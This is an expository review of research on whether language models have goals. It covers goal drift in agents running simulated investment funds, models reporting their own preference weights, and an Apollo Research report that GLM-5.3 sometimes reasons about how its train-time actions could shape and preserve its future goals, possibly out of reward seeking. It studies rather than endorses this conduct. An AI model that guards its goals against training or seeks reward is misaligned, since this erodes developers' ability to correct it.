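Another approach is to ask the model what it is trying to do. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* after giving four models a temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each managed a simulated investment fund meant to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Their instructions were to maximise profits first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and to return to cutting emissions once they had met a target.

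The longer the models had pursued profits, the worse they were at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the original goal almost perfectly even after 64. The models were more likely to keep stocks they had bought for profit than to buy more of them.

The models seem to have drifted because they were continuing a pattern, regardless of its purpose, which is a simpler explanation than a means becoming an end. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, the models mostly drifted much less. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random strings, the models drifted more as the number of these replies grew. The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive.

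In some runs, investors and staff also sent messages pressing for profits. At the end of these runs, the researchers asked each model to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with the original one, while GPT-4o mini usually did. Across the four models, misstated goals were associated with greater drift. This is some evidence that GPT-4o mini was no longer pursuing the original goal, rather than pursuing it badly. But it also had a record of its trades, so it may have inferred its goal from them, as an observer would.

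More recent models can state the right goal and still not act on it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a similar task. Pressure alone hardly affected them, but many drifted when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted.

In the longest version with a change of goals, most of the models identified the new goal and bought suitable stocks with new money, but kept unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole fund within ten rounds. Some apparent drift was probably a misunderstanding, since in another test GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently once the instructions made clear that its budget included the stocks it already held.

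### Asking a model what it gives weight to

A model that works out its goal from a transcript may know no more about itself than any other reader of that transcript. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested models that had no such transcript to read. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary decision-makers, such as Macbeth buying a flat. They assigned each character random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples contained the choices but not the weights.

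The researchers had the models make new choices for each character and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much weight they gave to each attribute. The answers correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people like in a flat cannot explain the result.

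After the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below those for people choosing homes. The training also helped with choices they had not trained the models to make, where GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. When the models learned to choose as Macbeth would, they may also have learned to describe his preferences.

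In *Worth the Weight*, 436 people and several language models chose between homes that differed in six ways, then reported how much each attribute had counted. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices less closely than people's reports matched theirs. ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people. This task may have been easier for the models than the Macbeth experiment, because ordinary preferences about homes are easier to guess than random ones.

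An accurate report of how much weight a model gives each feature of a flat reveals no more about the model's ends than a renter's report reveals about the renter's. The model's ends are even harder to infer when GPT-4o picks a flat with low ceilings for Macbeth, because it is predicting what a character would choose and need not want anything of its own.

### Whose goal GLM-5.3 was protecting

In October 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), which describes a model that sometimes reasons about keeping its goals. The researchers noticed this in transcripts of standard tests. Without any prompting, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its developers might use its answers for training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It appeared to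 treat the goals it was protecting as ones its developers wanted.

Suppose a model protects its honesty in this way. If it does so only because it believes the developers want an honest model, honesty is a means to giving them what they want, and the model should stop protecting it when it learns that they have changed their minds. If it keeps protecting honesty anyway, honesty may be one of its own ends, even though the developers put it there.

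Højmark and Newman suspect that GLM-5.3 learned in training to think about how tests work and to seek reward, and that its reasoning grew out of this habit. If so, being honest and following the developers' wishes might both be means to a high score. Researchers could check this by telling the model that nobody would score its answers or train on them, provided they could get the model to believe it.

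Aristotle distinguished living things, such as oaks, which have ends by nature, from artefacts, which have the ends that people give them. A bed, for example, is for sleeping on because people make and use it for that. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that AI systems are like beds in that their ends come from the people who design, train and use them.

This may be right about where GLM-5.3's goals came from, but it doesn't settle whose goals they are now. Parents teach their children to be honest, and the children may come to want honesty for its own sake. The comparison with a bed is also imperfect, because a bed does nothing to remain a bed, whereas GLM-5.3 sometimes considers its future goals when deciding what to do.

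### Whether there is a goal to find

Perhaps there is no fact about what a language model's goals are. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. According to one common definition, a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict its behaviour. They object that a successful prediction shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

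They give the example of a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. It may want that particular piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may even want to keep the cheese from another mouse. All these descriptions predict the same path, and we could always think of more.

They also doubt that looking inside would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained a program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that nothing inside them identifies it. But a better program might have succeeded, and this one was given only the networks' fixed settings, not their activity during a task.

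Arghal and colleagues did use a model's internal activity, training a program to decode from it where GPT-OSS-20B represented itself and the goal in ordinary mazes without keys. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Many of its apparent failures may therefore have been sensible steps towards where it represented the goal.

This is a good reply to Rajcic and Søgaard because it supports a claim about the goal with evidence from inside the model, but it is not conclusive. The model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent. Altering the activity in a single layer of the network never changed the model's next move, though altering every layer did. The program may therefore have decoded information that plays little part in choosing a move.

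The mouse example does not rule out a fact about the mouse's goal, either. The elimination test works here too, since a mouse that came only out of rivalry should lose interest once we remove the other mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we could never test every description, but we can rule out many. They accept that attributing goals can be useful, as long as researchers are clear about their assumptions.

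Researchers could also try to decode the model's map of the maze where the key is useless. If the map included a door, the model was probably fetching the key to open it, and was wrong only about the maze. If the map had no door, and the model went to the key in some mazes but not in others that were just as easy, there might be no settled answer to whether it wanted the key.
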